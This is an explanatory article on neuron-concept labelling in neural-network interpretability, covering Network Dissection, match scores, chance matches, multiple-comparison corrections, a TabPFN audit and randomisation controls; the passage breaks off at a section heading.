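# Chance matches between neurons and concepts: randomisation controls and what they establish

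## How neurons are matched to concepts

Interpretability research studies what goes on inside trained neural networks. One part of it, neuron labelling, attaches a human word or phrase, such as "lamp" or "past tense", to each neuron in a network. Usually a program scores every neuron against every concept on a long list and keeps the best-scoring concept as the label. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) names safety assessments, bias detection and model editing as possible uses for such labels. But the highest of a thousand scores tends to look impressive even when the neuron has nothing to do with the winning concept.

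### Neurons, directions and concepts

A neural network processes an input in stages called layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, the activation vector. *Math for AI safety* (2026) defines a neuron as one coordinate of this vector, and the number at that coordinate for a given input is the neuron's activation. Convolutional networks, which mostly process images, apply the same small filter at every position of the image. Each filter therefore produces a grid of numbers, called a channel, and researchers usually treat the whole channel as one neuron (or "unit").

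Take a layer with only two neurons, and show the network four images, two of which contain a lamp:

| Image | Lamp? | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | 0.8 × neuron 1 + 0.6 × neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desk lamp | yes | 4 | 1 | 3.8 |
| Bedside lamp | yes | 3 | 2 | 3.6 |
| Window | no | 1 | 3 | 2.6 |
| Dog | no | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |

The concept here is "lamp". A concept is a property that people have a name for and that the inputs are labelled for. The four labelled images are a very small probe dataset. Neuron 1 is more active on both lamp images than on either of the other two, so a search would probably label it "lamp".

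The last column measures a direction, which is a weighted combination of the layer's neurons. If each image is a point in a plane, the column gives how far that point lies along an arrow that goes 0.8 to the right and 0.6 up. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same picture for a "furriness" direction, where a point far along the arrow means that the network represents the input as very furry. Neuron 1 is also a direction, with weights 1 and 0.

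A concept may not lie along a single neuron's axis. If only a few concepts are present in any one input, a network can store more concepts than it has neurons by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. As *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out, once there are more concepts than neurons, they can't each have a neuron to themselves, so some neurons respond to several. Labelling single neurons therefore assumes that concepts align with the natural basis, the coordinate system in which each axis is one neuron.

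### The search, step by step

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced the procedure that later searches build on. Its probe dataset, Broden (short for "broadly and densely labeled"), merges five existing collections of annotated images. Most objects, parts and materials have pixel-level outlines. Textures and scenes have one label for the whole image, and every pixel also has one of eleven colour names. A single pixel can have several labels, so a spot on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

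*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), the longer version of the paper, gives a total of 1,197 concepts. (The counts per category add up to 1,376, perhaps because some words belong to more than one category.) A colour appears in 59,250 images on average, an object in 491 and a scene in 38. The minimum for any label is 10. All else equal, a score based on 38 images is much noisier than one based on thousands.

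For a neuron $k$ the search then goes as follows.

1. Run every image $x$ through the network and record the neuron's activation map, the grid of its activations at each position.
2. Find the level $T_k$ that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the whole dataset, so that $P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$.
3. Enlarge each map to the resolution of the annotations by bilinear interpolation, which fills in new pixels by averaging between neighbouring old ones. Mark the pixels that reach $T_k$. They form the neuron's mask, $M_k(x)$.
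4. Compare the mask with the region $L_c(x)$ that carries the label for concept $c$, and do this for every concept.
5. Call the neuron a detector for $c$ if the score exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass, keep the top one as the label.
6. Count how many different concepts have at least one detector in the layer. This is the number of unique detectors, so three "lamp" neurons add only one to it.

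The score in step 4 is intersection over union, or IoU:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The bars denote the number of pixels. The sums run over all images in the dataset that have at least one label of the same category as $c$.

For example, suppose the dataset is ten images of 100 by 100 pixels, or 100,000 pixels in total. The neuron's mask covers the top 0.5%, or about 500 pixels. Lamps cover 800 pixels, and 100 pixels lie in both. The union is 500 + 800 − 100 = 1,200 pixels, so the IoU is 100/1,200, or about 0.083. That is twice the threshold but low for a segmentation, since only a fifth of the mask falls on lamps and the mask covers only an eighth of the lamp area. It is still well above the IoU of about 0.003 expected from a single random mask of the same size, which would share about 4 pixels with the lamps.

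Real detectors look much like this. Bau, Zhou and colleagues' project page for *Network Dissection* shows units of ResNet-152, a much deeper image network, with labels such as "dog", "train" and "airplane" and IoUs between 0.087 and 0.293.

Both cut-offs are choices that affect the results. Moving the 0.04 threshold changes how many neurons count as detectors, but Bau and colleagues report that the ranking of networks stays the same. The 0.5% level has more influence on the labels. When Zhou and colleagues loosened it, neurons tended to get more generic labels, such as colours and textures; one unit that responded to paintings and another that responded to horses were both labelled "brown". A tight level also limits how high large concepts can score. In the example above, a concept that covers 20,000 pixels can't score above 500/20,000 = 0.025, even if the entire mask lies inside it.

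A label is also only the closest match on the list. The search labelled one AlexNet unit "chequered", but human annotators described it as "windows". A neuron that detects the corner of a room would get no sensible label, because Broden has no such concept. Later versions changed the list and the cut-offs. For example, in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues used the top 1% of positions and 1,825 concepts, with a segmentation model in place of human outlines. They still dropped matches below 0.04.

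### The human check

Bau and colleagues had paid raters check the original method's labels for neurons in AlexNet, an early image classifier, using a version trained to classify scenes. For each neuron, raters saw a phrase and fifteen images with the most strongly activating patches highlighted, and voted on whether the phrase described most of the patches. Some phrases came from the search and others from people who had described the same neurons in an earlier study. Zhou and colleagues add that the raters did not know the source of each phrase.

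At conv5, the last convolutional layer, raters judged 71% of the method's labels descriptive, compared with 91% of the human-written ones. The method did worse in the earlier layers, with 37% at conv1 and between 54% and 59% in the next three. Its results at conv5 varied widely by type of concept. Raters judged 75% of its object labels descriptive, compared with 90% of the human ones, but only 39% of its texture labels, compared with 96%. For scenes, the method scored higher than the human phrases, 86% to 81%, though on only 21 neurons.

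These numbers are decent, but raters judged the method's labels only on the 194 of conv5's 256 neurons for which people had already found a valid description. Chance matches would presumably be concentrated among the other 62. Counting all 62 as failures would lower the 71% to about 54%.

The raters also saw only images on which the neuron was highly active. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) illustrate the problem in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* with a neuron that responds to pets. The label "animal" fits all of its top images, even though the neuron does not respond to bears or flamingos.

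### Other scores

IoU requires reducing each activation to yes or no, but many searches use scores that keep the activation's full range. The simplest such score is correlation. In the toy layer above, the correlation with "lamp" is 0.95 for neuron 1, −0.30 for neuron 2 and 0.83 for the mixture in the last column.

*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) uses the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random input with the concept produces a higher activation than a random input without it. Neuron 1 and the mixture both have a perfect AUC of 1.0, so whether neuron 1 looks better than the mixture depends on the score used. Average precision, which *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) applies to language models, also depends on how inputs rank by activation, and is high when the inputs with the concept rank first.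 Mutual information measures how much one learns about the label from the activation, and can detect nonlinear relationships.

Some newer methods do not use a fixed list of concepts. Bills and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write a short explanation for each of about 300,000 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 then guessed each neuron's activations from its explanation, and the score was the correlation between the guessed and actual activations. *LINE* (2026) uses a language model to label the neurons of vision networks. Methods that use free text still search through candidate concepts, but the list of candidates is longer and less visible.

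### What people conclude from a match

The weakest conclusion is that the neuron correlates with the concept, meaning that its activation tends to be higher where there are lamps. All the scores above measure some version of this correlation, at least on the probe dataset.

Someone who speaks of "the lamp neuron" usually means that the neuron matches lamps better than other directions in the layer would. Bau and colleagues considered two hypotheses. The first is that interpretable concepts turn up along most directions, so one could label a random combination of neurons just as well as a single neuron. The second is that such matches are unusual, and training has aligned concepts with individual neurons. They took the first as the default because earlier work had found "no distinction" between high-level units and random combinations of them, and they rotated the layer at random to decide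 between the two.

A further claim is that the network uses the neuron for the concept, so that information about lamps passes through this neuron on its way to the output. Match scores can't establish this, because they come from recording activations without changing them. Huang and colleagues distinguish a concept that a neuron encodes from one that the model uses. The standard test for use is to intervene, and *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) describes the basic version, which removes one unit at a time and measures the drop in accuracy overall and for each class.

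The evidence from such interventions is mixed. In 2020, Bau and colleagues set four of the 512 units in a late layer of a scene classifier to zero. Its accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing gives 50%. The four units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees, which are all plausible features of a ski resort. But the researchers had chosen the units by how much removing them reduced accuracy, and looked at the concepts afterwards. The experiment is therefore better evidence that important units match sensible concepts than that a unit with a good match is important.

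A neuron that matches a concept may not have the causal role the match suggests. *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020) reports that removing some of the selective units improved classification. Huang and colleagues intervened on GPT-2 XL neurons with high-scoring explanations and found little to no causal effect of the kind the explanations would predict.

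A neuron can correlate strongly with lamps even if many other directions correlate with them equally well and nothing later in the network depends on the neuron.

### Two kinds of chance

A good match can also be luck, in two quite different ways.

Chance from sampling means a high score that arises because the probe dataset is finite and that would disappear on new data. In the toy example, two of the four images can rank highest in six ways, so a neuron unrelated to lamps would rank both lamps first one time in six. Larger datasets make such a match rarer for any one neuron and concept, but a search tests many combinations. With 256 neurons and 1,197 concepts, it produces about 306,000 scores.

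*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) reports what may be a chance match. Knauer and Rodner used mutual information to search all neuron-concept pairs in TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables. The data were hospital emergency records, and the concepts were diagnostic codes. In one of four prediction tasks, the best pair was neuron 62 of layer 1 and the code for transport accidents. No other neuron in the network had as much mutual information with that code, but some neuron has to come first for every code, and the p-value after correction for the number of comparisons was 1.00. The best pair in a second task had a p-value of 0.89, and the other two tasks gave significant results. A high p-value doesn't prove that a match is accidental, and the test assumed that scores are independent across neurons and concepts, which Knauer and Rodner list as a limitation.

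Shuffling the labels avoids that assumption. In *ConceptTracer*, Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026) move each record's whole set of codes to another record at random. Codes that tend to occur together still do, but the shuffle removes any link between codes and activations. They repeat this many times and count how often the shuffled data produce a score as high as the real one. Fewer than 1% of the neurons were significantly tied to specific concepts.

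Chance from direction is a high score that persists on new data but that an arbitrary direction in the same layer would also reach. For example, nobody chose the weights of the mixture in the toy table to detect lamps, but it still ranks both lamps above the other two images. If the layer as a whole carries a lot of information about lamps, many directions will pick up some of it, and a few of those will happen to be neurons.

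Showing that a neuron matches a concept better than other directions in its layer requires comparing their scores on the same images with their real labels. Testing the neuron on new images is not enough. Unit 150 in the 2020 scene classifier was labelled "airplane" with an IoU of 0.09. On a separate image collection, Bau and colleagues found that a simple threshold on its activation distinguished airplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy. This makes sampling chance a poor explanation for the label, but it doesn't show how well a random combination of the layer's 512 units would have done. Shuffling the labels doesn't show this either, because it breaks the link between the concept and every direction in the layer at once, so the neuron and the random combination could both easily beat the shuffled scores.

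## How many matches chance alone produces

### Counting the comparisons

A search over the 256 neurons of AlexNet's conv5 and the 1,197 concepts of Broden compares 256 × 1,197 = 306,432 pairs. Suppose no neuron is related to any concept, and a researcher tests each pair separately, accepting it if its p-value, the probability that an unrelated pair would score at least as high, is below 0.05. About 15,300 pairs will pass, an average of about 60 concepts per neuron, so practically every neuron will get a "significant" label.

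Smaller searches can also produce many false discoveries. *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores* (2026) looks for directed connections among 80 neurons. With 6,320 possible connections, about 316 false discoveries are expected at the 0.05 level.

The count should include every comparison the researcher could have reported. Trying a second layer or match score adds comparisons, even if the researcher reports only the better run.

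Neurons are usually correlated with one another, and so are concepts. These correlations make false positives cluster but don't change their expected number. A neuron that happens to be active on a few bedroom photos will match "bed", "pillow" and "bedroom" together, and three related labels look more convincing than one.

### The dead salmon

The best-known demonstration of the problem comes from brain imaging. Functional MRI records a signal related to blood oxygen in thousands of small volumes called voxels, and researchers test each voxel for a response to the task. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in the scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling.

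Bennett and colleagues showed photographs to a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner and compared the signal during the photographs with the signal at rest, using a threshold of p < 0.001. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed, including a cluster of 81 cubic millimetres inside the brain cavity. When they controlled the family-wise error rate or the false discovery rate, no voxels passed, even with the permitted error rate relaxed to 0.25.

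At that threshold, about eight false positives are expected among 8,064 voxels. The standard processing smooths the images, so neighbouring voxels tend to pass together, and finding sixteen is not very surprising.

Many researchers at the time used a strict threshold and a minimum cluster size instead of a correction. In the journal version of the paper, Bennett and colleagues cite simulations in which p < 0.005 and a minimum of ten voxels almost always produced significant clusters from pure noise. They also counted how many brain-imaging studies had applied a correction, and found 193 of 260 in the 2008 volume of the journal *NeuroImage* and 9 of 42 at one conference poster session. Bzdok (2016) recounts in *Classical Statistics and Statistical Learning in Imaging Neuroscience* that the field at first reported uncorrected or Bonferroni-corrected findings and later moved towards the false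 discovery rate and cluster-level methods.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with BERT, a language model, using random weights. Across 300 film-review sentences, some components of its activations correlated with sentiment at p < 0.05. The paper deliberately reports these correlations without correcting for multiple comparisons and describes them as unlikely to survive correction. A simple classifier trained on the same activations also predicted sentiment better than chance. Correction helps less with the classifier result, and the paper recommends comparing trained networks with randomised ones.

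### Three corrections

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. For 306,432 pairs and a family-wise error rate of 0.05, each pair needs a p-value below 0.05/306,432, or about 1.6 in 10 million. This keeps the probability of at least one false positive to at most 0.05, because that probability can't exceed the sum of the individual probabilities.

That argument holds whether or not the pairs are independent, but the correction is stricter than necessary when they overlap. If the list contained every concept twice under different names, the threshold would halve, even though the copies add no new opportunities for a chance match. Bennett and colleagues raise this objection about voxels.

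The Bonferroni correction often loses only a little statistical power when tests are correlated. A p-value of 1.6 in 10 million corresponds to a correlation about 5.2 standard errors from zero. If the 306,432 pairs amounted to only a tenth as many independent tests, the right cut-off would be about 4.8 standard errors. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026), which tests for links within neural representations, found the same structures with every correction it applied, so it used Bonferroni, the strictest.

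The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate instead. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{m}\,\alpha$$

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure ranks the pairs from smallest p-value to largest and finds the last pair whose p-value is no greater than its rank times the Bonferroni threshold. It then accepts that pair and all those before it. Suppose 1,000 pairs pass at $\alpha = 0.05$. The cut-off is then 1,000 times the Bonferroni threshold, or 1.6 in 10,000, and on average at most 50 of the 1,000 are false.

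The guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively dependent, meaning roughly that a high score for one pair doesn't make high scores for others less likely. Concept lists can violate this. An image whose scene is labelled "kitchen" can't also be labelled "street", so the scores for the two concepts may be negatively correlated. The Benjamini-Yekutieli version allows any dependence, but divides the cut-off by $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/m$, which makes the cut-off about 13 times stricter for 306,432 pairs.

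Correlated concepts also make the 5% harder to interpret, because the share of pairs that are false can differ from the share of neurons with false labels. Suppose 20 neurons each match ten related concepts, giving 200 true pairs, and ten other neurons each have one false match. Fewer than 5% of the 210 pairs are false, but a third of the 30 neurons have false labels.

The maximum-score permutation test estimates the effect of correlation from the data:

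1. Shuffle the labels across inputs, keeping each input's set of labels together.
2. Recompute the scores of all pairs and write down only the highest.
3. Repeat $B$ times, which gives $B$ highest scores from data without any real matches.
4. For each real score, count the number $b$ of shuffles whose highest score was at least as high. The corrected p-value is $(b+1)/(B+1)$.

*AGFS-Tractometry* (2025) applies the same logic to brain scans, using the largest cluster of differences instead of the highest score. Because each shuffle preserves the correlations among neurons and among concepts, duplicates on the list don't make the test stricter. The number of shuffles limits how small a p-value can get, though 20 are enough to allow one below 0.05.

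One weakness is that the highest score in each shuffle tends to come from a pair with noisy scores. If a few rare concepts often score 0.5 by luck, a common concept must also beat 0.5, even if its own chance scores never exceed 0.1. The Westfall-Young min-P method, which *SeqMaestro* (2026) offers for features of DNA sequences, converts each score into a p-value for that feature and then takes the smallest p-value in each shuffle. It needs many more shuffles because it also computes the p-values from them.

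### The largest correlation to expect

For correlation, there is a simple formula for how high the best chance match is likely to be. Take $m$ unrelated neuron-concept pairs measured on $n$ independent inputs. When $n$ is large, each correlation $r$ multiplied by $\sqrt{n}$ behaves approximately like a standard normal variable $Z$. Strong negative correlations count as well, so the search effectively takes the maximum of $2m$ variables, the $Z$s and their negatives. Call it $M$. For any positive number $\lambda$,

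$$e^{\lambda E[M]} \le E\left[e^{\lambda M}\right] \le \sum_{i=1}^{2m} E\left[e^{\lambda Z_i}\right] = 2m\,e^{\lambda^2/2}$$

The first step is Jensen's inequality, and the second holds because the largest of several positive terms can't exceed their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by $\lambda$ gives $E[M] \le \ln(2m)/\lambda + \lambda/2$. The right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda = \sqrt{2\ln(2m)}$. Substituting that value and dividing by $\sqrt{n}$ gives

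$$E\left[\max |r|\right] \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2m)}{n}}$$

None of the steps assumes that the pairs are independent of each other. For the 306,432 pairs the bound is $5.16/\sqrt{n}$:

| Inputs in the probe dataset | Bound on the largest chance correlation |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 0.16 |
| 60,000 | 0.02 |

With 100 inputs, the highest correlation among 306,432 unrelated pairs might therefore be about 0.5. Sampling chance can't plausibly explain a correlation that high with 60,000 inputs, roughly the size of Broden.

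The bound depends far more on the number of inputs than on the length of the concept list. Quadrupling the inputs halves it, while doubling the list raises it by less than 3%. Replacing the 1,197 concepts with a million phrases would raise it by only about 23%.

The normal approximation can fail badly for rare concepts and for neurons that are seldom active. A neuron that responds to one of 60,000 images has a correlation of 1.0 with any concept whose only labelled example is that image. Broden's minimum of ten images per label excludes this extreme case, but for concepts near the minimum, a permutation test is safer than the normal approximation.

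The formula also applies only to pairs whose true correlation is zero. With 60,000 inputs, a true correlation of 0.05 is 12 standard errors from zero and passes any of the corrections. Correlations of that size are probably very common in a trained layer, because brightness, texture and whether a photo was taken indoors are all related to many concepts. Random mixtures of neurons will have them too, so a large dataset removes matches caused by sampling noise, but a randomly chosen direction can still match a concept.

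### Chance overlap between masks

The scores in *Network Dissection* are overlaps rather than correlations, but the expected chance value is just as easy to work out. Let the neuron's mask cover a share $p$ of all locations and the concept a share $q$. If the two are independent, they overlap on a share $pq$, so in a large dataset

$$\mathrm{IoU} \approx \frac{pq}{p + q - pq}$$

The denominator is never smaller than $q$, so the fraction can't exceed $p$. With a mask that covers 0.5% of locations, the expected IoU is below 0.005 for any independent concept, whatever its size. The detector threshold of 0.04 is at least eight times as high.

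If lamps cover 0.8% of the pixels, about 0.8% of the mask would fall on them by chance, but a tenth of it must fall on them to reach a score of 0.04. In a large dataset, a coincidence in one photo is not enough to produce that much overlap. A concept must also cover at least 0.02% of the pixels to reach 0.04, which in 60,000 images of equal size is the area of 12 whole images.

Sampling luck is therefore a poor explanation for most of the detectors that Bau and colleagues found. But the formula assumes that the direction and the concept are independent, which is a strong condition. Sky is usually bright and at the top of a photo, so a direction that responds to bright upper regions would overlap with sky far more than the formula predicts, without specifically detecting sky.

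### Selection bias in the winning score

Even when a match is real, the search tends to overstate it. Suppose that all 256 neurons have a true correlation of 0.1 with "lamp" and that the probe dataset has 100 images. Each measured correlation is off by about 0.1 in either direction. If these errors are independent, the best neuron will score nearly 0.4, because the search selects the neuron with the largest positive error. On new images, its expected correlation is 0.1.

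Bennett and colleagues call this the "non-independence error" and treat it as a separate problem from multiple comparisons. Correcting for multiple comparisons can show that the selected correlation is unlikely to be zero, but it doesn't lower the reported value from 0.4 to 0.1.

The remedy is to choose the label on one part of the data and report its score on another. Selecting one concept per neuron on the first half leaves only 256 pairs to test on the second, which raises the Bonferroni threshold from 1.6 in 10 million to about 2 in 10,000. With 1,000 inputs in total, the easier threshold almost exactly makes up for the lost data, and the smallest correlation that passes is about 0.17 with or without the split. The held-out score is also unbiased.

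Related inputs, such as two frames of a video or two hospital visits by one patient, have to go into the same half. Otherwise chance matches in the first half carry over into the second.

### Longer labels score higher

Letting a search combine concepts greatly increases the number of possible labels. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, joined concepts with AND, OR and NOT to produce labels such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". They searched for labels for the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, using 1,105 basic concepts. The mean best IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts.

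There are about $7 \times 10^{23}$ ways to choose ten of the 1,105 concepts and join them with OR, not counting other formulas. Mu and Andreas searched only a small part of this space, keeping the ten best formulas at each step and trying to extend each by another concept. If AND, OR and AND NOT are all possible extensions, this gives about 33,000 candidates per step and 300,000 per neuron, compared with 1,105 per neuron in the original search.

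The score can only go up, since the longer formulas include the single concepts. Mu and Andreas report that the gain is statistically significant ($p = 2 \times 10^{-9}$), but such a score will easily pass that test. The relevant comparison is with the gain for meaningless masks or on held-out images, and the main text gives neither.

How little an extra term has to contribute follows from the definition of IoU. Adding "OR tennis court" raises the score whenever

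$$\frac{\text{new pixels inside the mask}}{\text{new pixels outside it}} > \text{current IoU}$$

At an IoU of 0.06, six new pixels inside the mask are enough to offset a hundred outside it. That ratio is still about twelve times the rate for an unrelated concept, so common concepts won't qualify by chance. A rare concept that appears in only a handful of images might, and the search has thousands of chances to find one.

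Mu and Andreas also found that only 42% of the single-concept labels were unique to one neuron, compared with 100% of the ten-concept labels, and took this as a sign of specialisation. But there are so many possible ten-concept formulas that two neurons with slightly different masks would rarely get the same one, whatever they respond to.

Some of the longer labels do seem to be better descriptions. Unit 106 has the single label "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. Its ten-term formula scores 0.17 and lists pitches, courts and baseball fields, which suggests the unit responds to sports grounds in general. Better evidence comes from experiments outside the search. The unit labelled as non-blue water contributes to the class "swimming hole". When Mu and Andreas coloured the water blue in one photo of a swimming hole, the classifier's output changed to "grotto".

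A high score can also come from a label that is true of almost everything. Mu and Andreas ran a second experiment on a network that compares pairs of sentences, and counted a neuron as active whenever its activation was above zero. Unit 473 reached an IoU of 0.586, far above any of the image scores. Its formula requires a noun in the first sentence and excludes "sleeping", "alone" and "nobody" from the second, and most sentence pairs meet these conditions. Mu and Andreas call the unit "unclear". If a neuron is active on 60% of inputs, a label that fits every input has an IoU of 0.6, so a threshold such as 0.04 is meaningful only when the mask is small.

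### Auditing a search: TabPFN

Knauer and Rodner's search of TabPFN, the network for tables, is a good case to check in detail because they publish all the formulas. Their version has 12 layers of 192 neurons, so $N = 2{,}304$. The main results use the broadest groups of diagnostic codes as concepts, and there are $C = 24$ of these groups.

For each neuron $i$ and code $j$ they estimate the mutual information and then convert it into a rank. The tail value $\hat p_{ij}$ is the share of neurons with at least as much mutual information with that code. From it they calculate two scores:

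$$\mathrm{surprisal}_{ij} = -\ln \hat p_{ij} \qquad \mathrm{selectivity}_{ij} = \frac{\mathrm{surprisal}_{ij}}{\sum_{c} \mathrm{surprisal}_{ic}}$$

A neuron has high surprisal for a code when it is near the top of the ranking for that code. Its selectivity is the share of its total surprisal that belongs to that code. For each of four prediction tasks, Knauer and Rodner rescaled both scores and selected the neuron-code pair with the highest sum. The ranks in the table follow from the surprisals.

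| Prediction task | Neuron | Code | Neuron's rank for the code | Surprisal | Selectivity | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care within 12 hours | 113, layer 12 | Congenital malformations | 5th | 6.13 | 0.73 | 0.0000021 |
| Hospitalisation | 49, layer 8 | Transport accidents | 7th | 5.80 | 0.62 | 0.0057 |
| Death in hospital | 78, layer 9 | Transport accidents | 7th | 5.80 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
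| Critical outcome | 62, layer 1 | Transport accidents | 1st | 7.74 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

The two significant results would remain so after a further correction for having run four tasks. The p-values come from this formula:

$$p = \min\left(2NC \cdot \min\left(\hat p_{ij},\ (1-\mathrm{selectivity}_{ij})^{C-1}\right),\ 1\right)$$

The formula takes the smaller of two p-values, one for selectivity and one for surprisal, and multiplies it by the number of tests, $2NC$, for $N$ neurons and $C$ codes. The surprisal p-value can never produce a significant result. Its smallest possible value is $1/N$, for the neuron that ranks first, and multiplying that by $2NC$ gives $2C$, or 48 for 24 codes, which the formula caps at 1. Ranking discards the strength of the association, so the best neuron for a code that the network represents clearly gets the same surprisal as the best neuron for random labels. Knauer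 and Rodner acknowledge that ranking reduces statistical power and that selectivity effectively determines the outcome.

The selectivity part assumes that a neuron's surprisals for different codes are independent and each average 1. For neuron 113, the surprisals of all codes add up to 6.13/0.73, or about 8.4. The other codes together account for only 2.3 of that total, whereas the assumption predicts around 20. The p-value is tiny mainly because the neuron ranks so low for these other codes. For a typical one, roughly 90% of neurons carry at least as much information.

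This can happen if a neuron's activation hardly varies between patients. Such a neuron would rank near the bottom for most codes, so its surprisals wouldn't be independent. For a rare code, the mutual information estimates are mostly noise, and the same neuron could land anywhere in the ranking. If 230 of the 2,304 neurons were like this, we would expect one in the top five for about every second rare code. It is only a guess that neuron 113 is one of them, but congenital malformations and transport accidents are presumably rare diagnoses in an emergency department. The Bonferroni factor doesn't help, because it corrects for the number of p-values and is valid only if each one is right.

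The published p-values also don't quite match the formula. With 24 codes, the formula gives about 0.000000009, 0.00002, 0.003 and 1.00, which would make three of the four results significant. The published values would fit the formula if only 16 to 20 codes counted in each task, perhaps because some codes did not occur in the reduced samples. The sample for death in hospital had 512 records.

### What ConceptTracer adds

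Knauer and colleagues replaced most of this procedure in the later *ConceptTracer*. They use the normalised mutual information itself instead of its rank, so a strong association can be significant on its own. They obtain p-values by shuffling records and correct them using the maximum score. The shuffled data also include neurons that hardly vary, so the comparison accounts for the high selectivities these neurons reach by chance. They also dropped codes with a prevalence below 100.

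The new search covered 24 layers and up to 660 codes at three levels of detail, or about 3 million pairs. At most 46 of the 4,608 neurons passed. Neither congenital malformations nor transport accidents appear among the leading pairs in any of the four tasks. Those pairs instead involve codes such as depressive episodes, heart failure and obesity. This fits the suspicion that the earlier top matches arose by chance, but the new study also used a later version of TabPFN, different samples and different scores, so the better test may not be the only reason for the change.

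Knauer and colleagues don't state how many shuffles they ran. At least 39 are needed to reach 0.05, because they combine the two p-values with a Bonferroni correction. It is also unclear whether they still use the smaller p-value, as in the earlier formula. If they do, a pair can pass on saliency or selectivity alone.

### What finite probe data can guarantee

A p-value concerns only whether a match is better than nothing. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask how far a measured score can be from the score on unlimited data. Their main theorem covers one neuron $f$ and a finite list $C$ of concepts. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, every concept on the list satisfies

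$$\left|\widehat{\mathrm{sim}}(f,c) - \mathrm{sim}(f,c)\right| \le r\left(\delta/|C|\right)$$

Here $\widehat{\mathrm{sim}}$ is the measured match score, $\mathrm{sim}$ is the true one, and $r$ is an error margin that depends on the type of score and the size of the dataset. The proof adds up the probabilities of an error for each concept, as in the Bonferroni correction. The measured score of the winning concept can be too high by at most $r$, and that of the truly best concept on the list too low by at most $r$, so the winner's true score is at most $2r$ below the best concept's.

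For accuracy, the share of inputs on which neuron and label agree, the margin is $\sqrt{\ln(2|C|/\delta)/(2n)}$. With 1,197 concepts and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is 0.07 for 1,000 inputs and under 0.01 for 60,000. Like the largest chance correlation, it depends on the number of concepts only through a logarithm.

For AUC, the margin is wider for rare concepts because it depends on the share $\rho$ of inputs that contain the concept, with $2\rho(1-\rho)n$ replacing $2n$. With 60,000 images, a concept present in half of them has a margin of about 0.02. For a Broden scene with the average of 38 images, the margin is 0.38, which is nearly useless for a score where guessing gives 0.5. These are worst-case limits, so the actual error will usually be smaller. But in simulations of a concept with a frequency of 0.1%, Yan and colleagues found that AUC and recall converged much more slowly than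 precision and IoU.

For IoU, only the samples in the union count. Reducing the margin to 0.04, which equals the detector threshold, requires about 3,400 independent samples in the union. Pixels from the same image are not independent, so a union of 3,400 pixels is not enough.

Yan and colleagues also measure how stable a label is. They resample the dataset with replacement 100 times and repeat the search on each new dataset. Instead of a single label, each neuron gets a set of candidate concepts, made by adding the most frequent top matches until they account for at least 95 of the 100 runs. They prove a lower bound on the probability that this set contains the right concept, provided that the concept is among those searched and beats all others by a fixed margin.

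The proof assumes that the 100 runs are independent, which seems too optimistic. If the original images favour the wrong concept by accident, most of the resampled datasets will too. The procedure is still useful for spotting labels that depend on a few images.

The theorems hold for any function of the input. Yan and colleagues explicitly include linear combinations of neurons, so the guarantee is the same for a randomly chosen direction as for a neuron.

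## Choosing what to randomise

We need different null tests to find out whether a neuron matches a concept better than other directions do, or whether training contributed to the match. More probe data can't answer such questions. Each test works by randomising one part of the analysis, repeating the search and checking how much of the result remains.

| What to randomise | What this destroys | What this preserves | Question | Cost of one draw |
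|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, across all inputs | Every link between concepts and activations | Activations; correlations among neurons and among concepts | Could the match come from a finite dataset? | New scores from stored activations |
| Labels, within limits set by the data | Links that go beyond position, document or scene | The same, plus the shape of regions and passages | Does the neuron follow the concept or only its usual surroundings? | The same, plus some thought about which labels may trade places |
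| Axes (random rotation) | The natural basis | All information in the layer | Do concepts match neurons better than arbitrary directions? | One matrix multiplication and a new search |
| All weights | Everything the network learned | Architecture, inputs, labels | Did the match require training? | A full run of the probe dataset through a new network |
| Weights of one block | What that block learned | Everything before the block | Did the block create the match or pass it on? | A run from that block onwards |
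| Nothing; use an earlier checkpoint | What the network learned later | What it had learned by then | When did the match appear? | A full run, if a saved copy exists |

A block is one of the repeated groups of layers that make up most modern networks, and a checkpoint is a copy of the network saved during training. The current revision of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a position paper from December 2025, recommends most of these tests and notes that shuffled labels, rotations and single random blocks take no more computation than one pass through the network.

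### Labels that can't trade places freely

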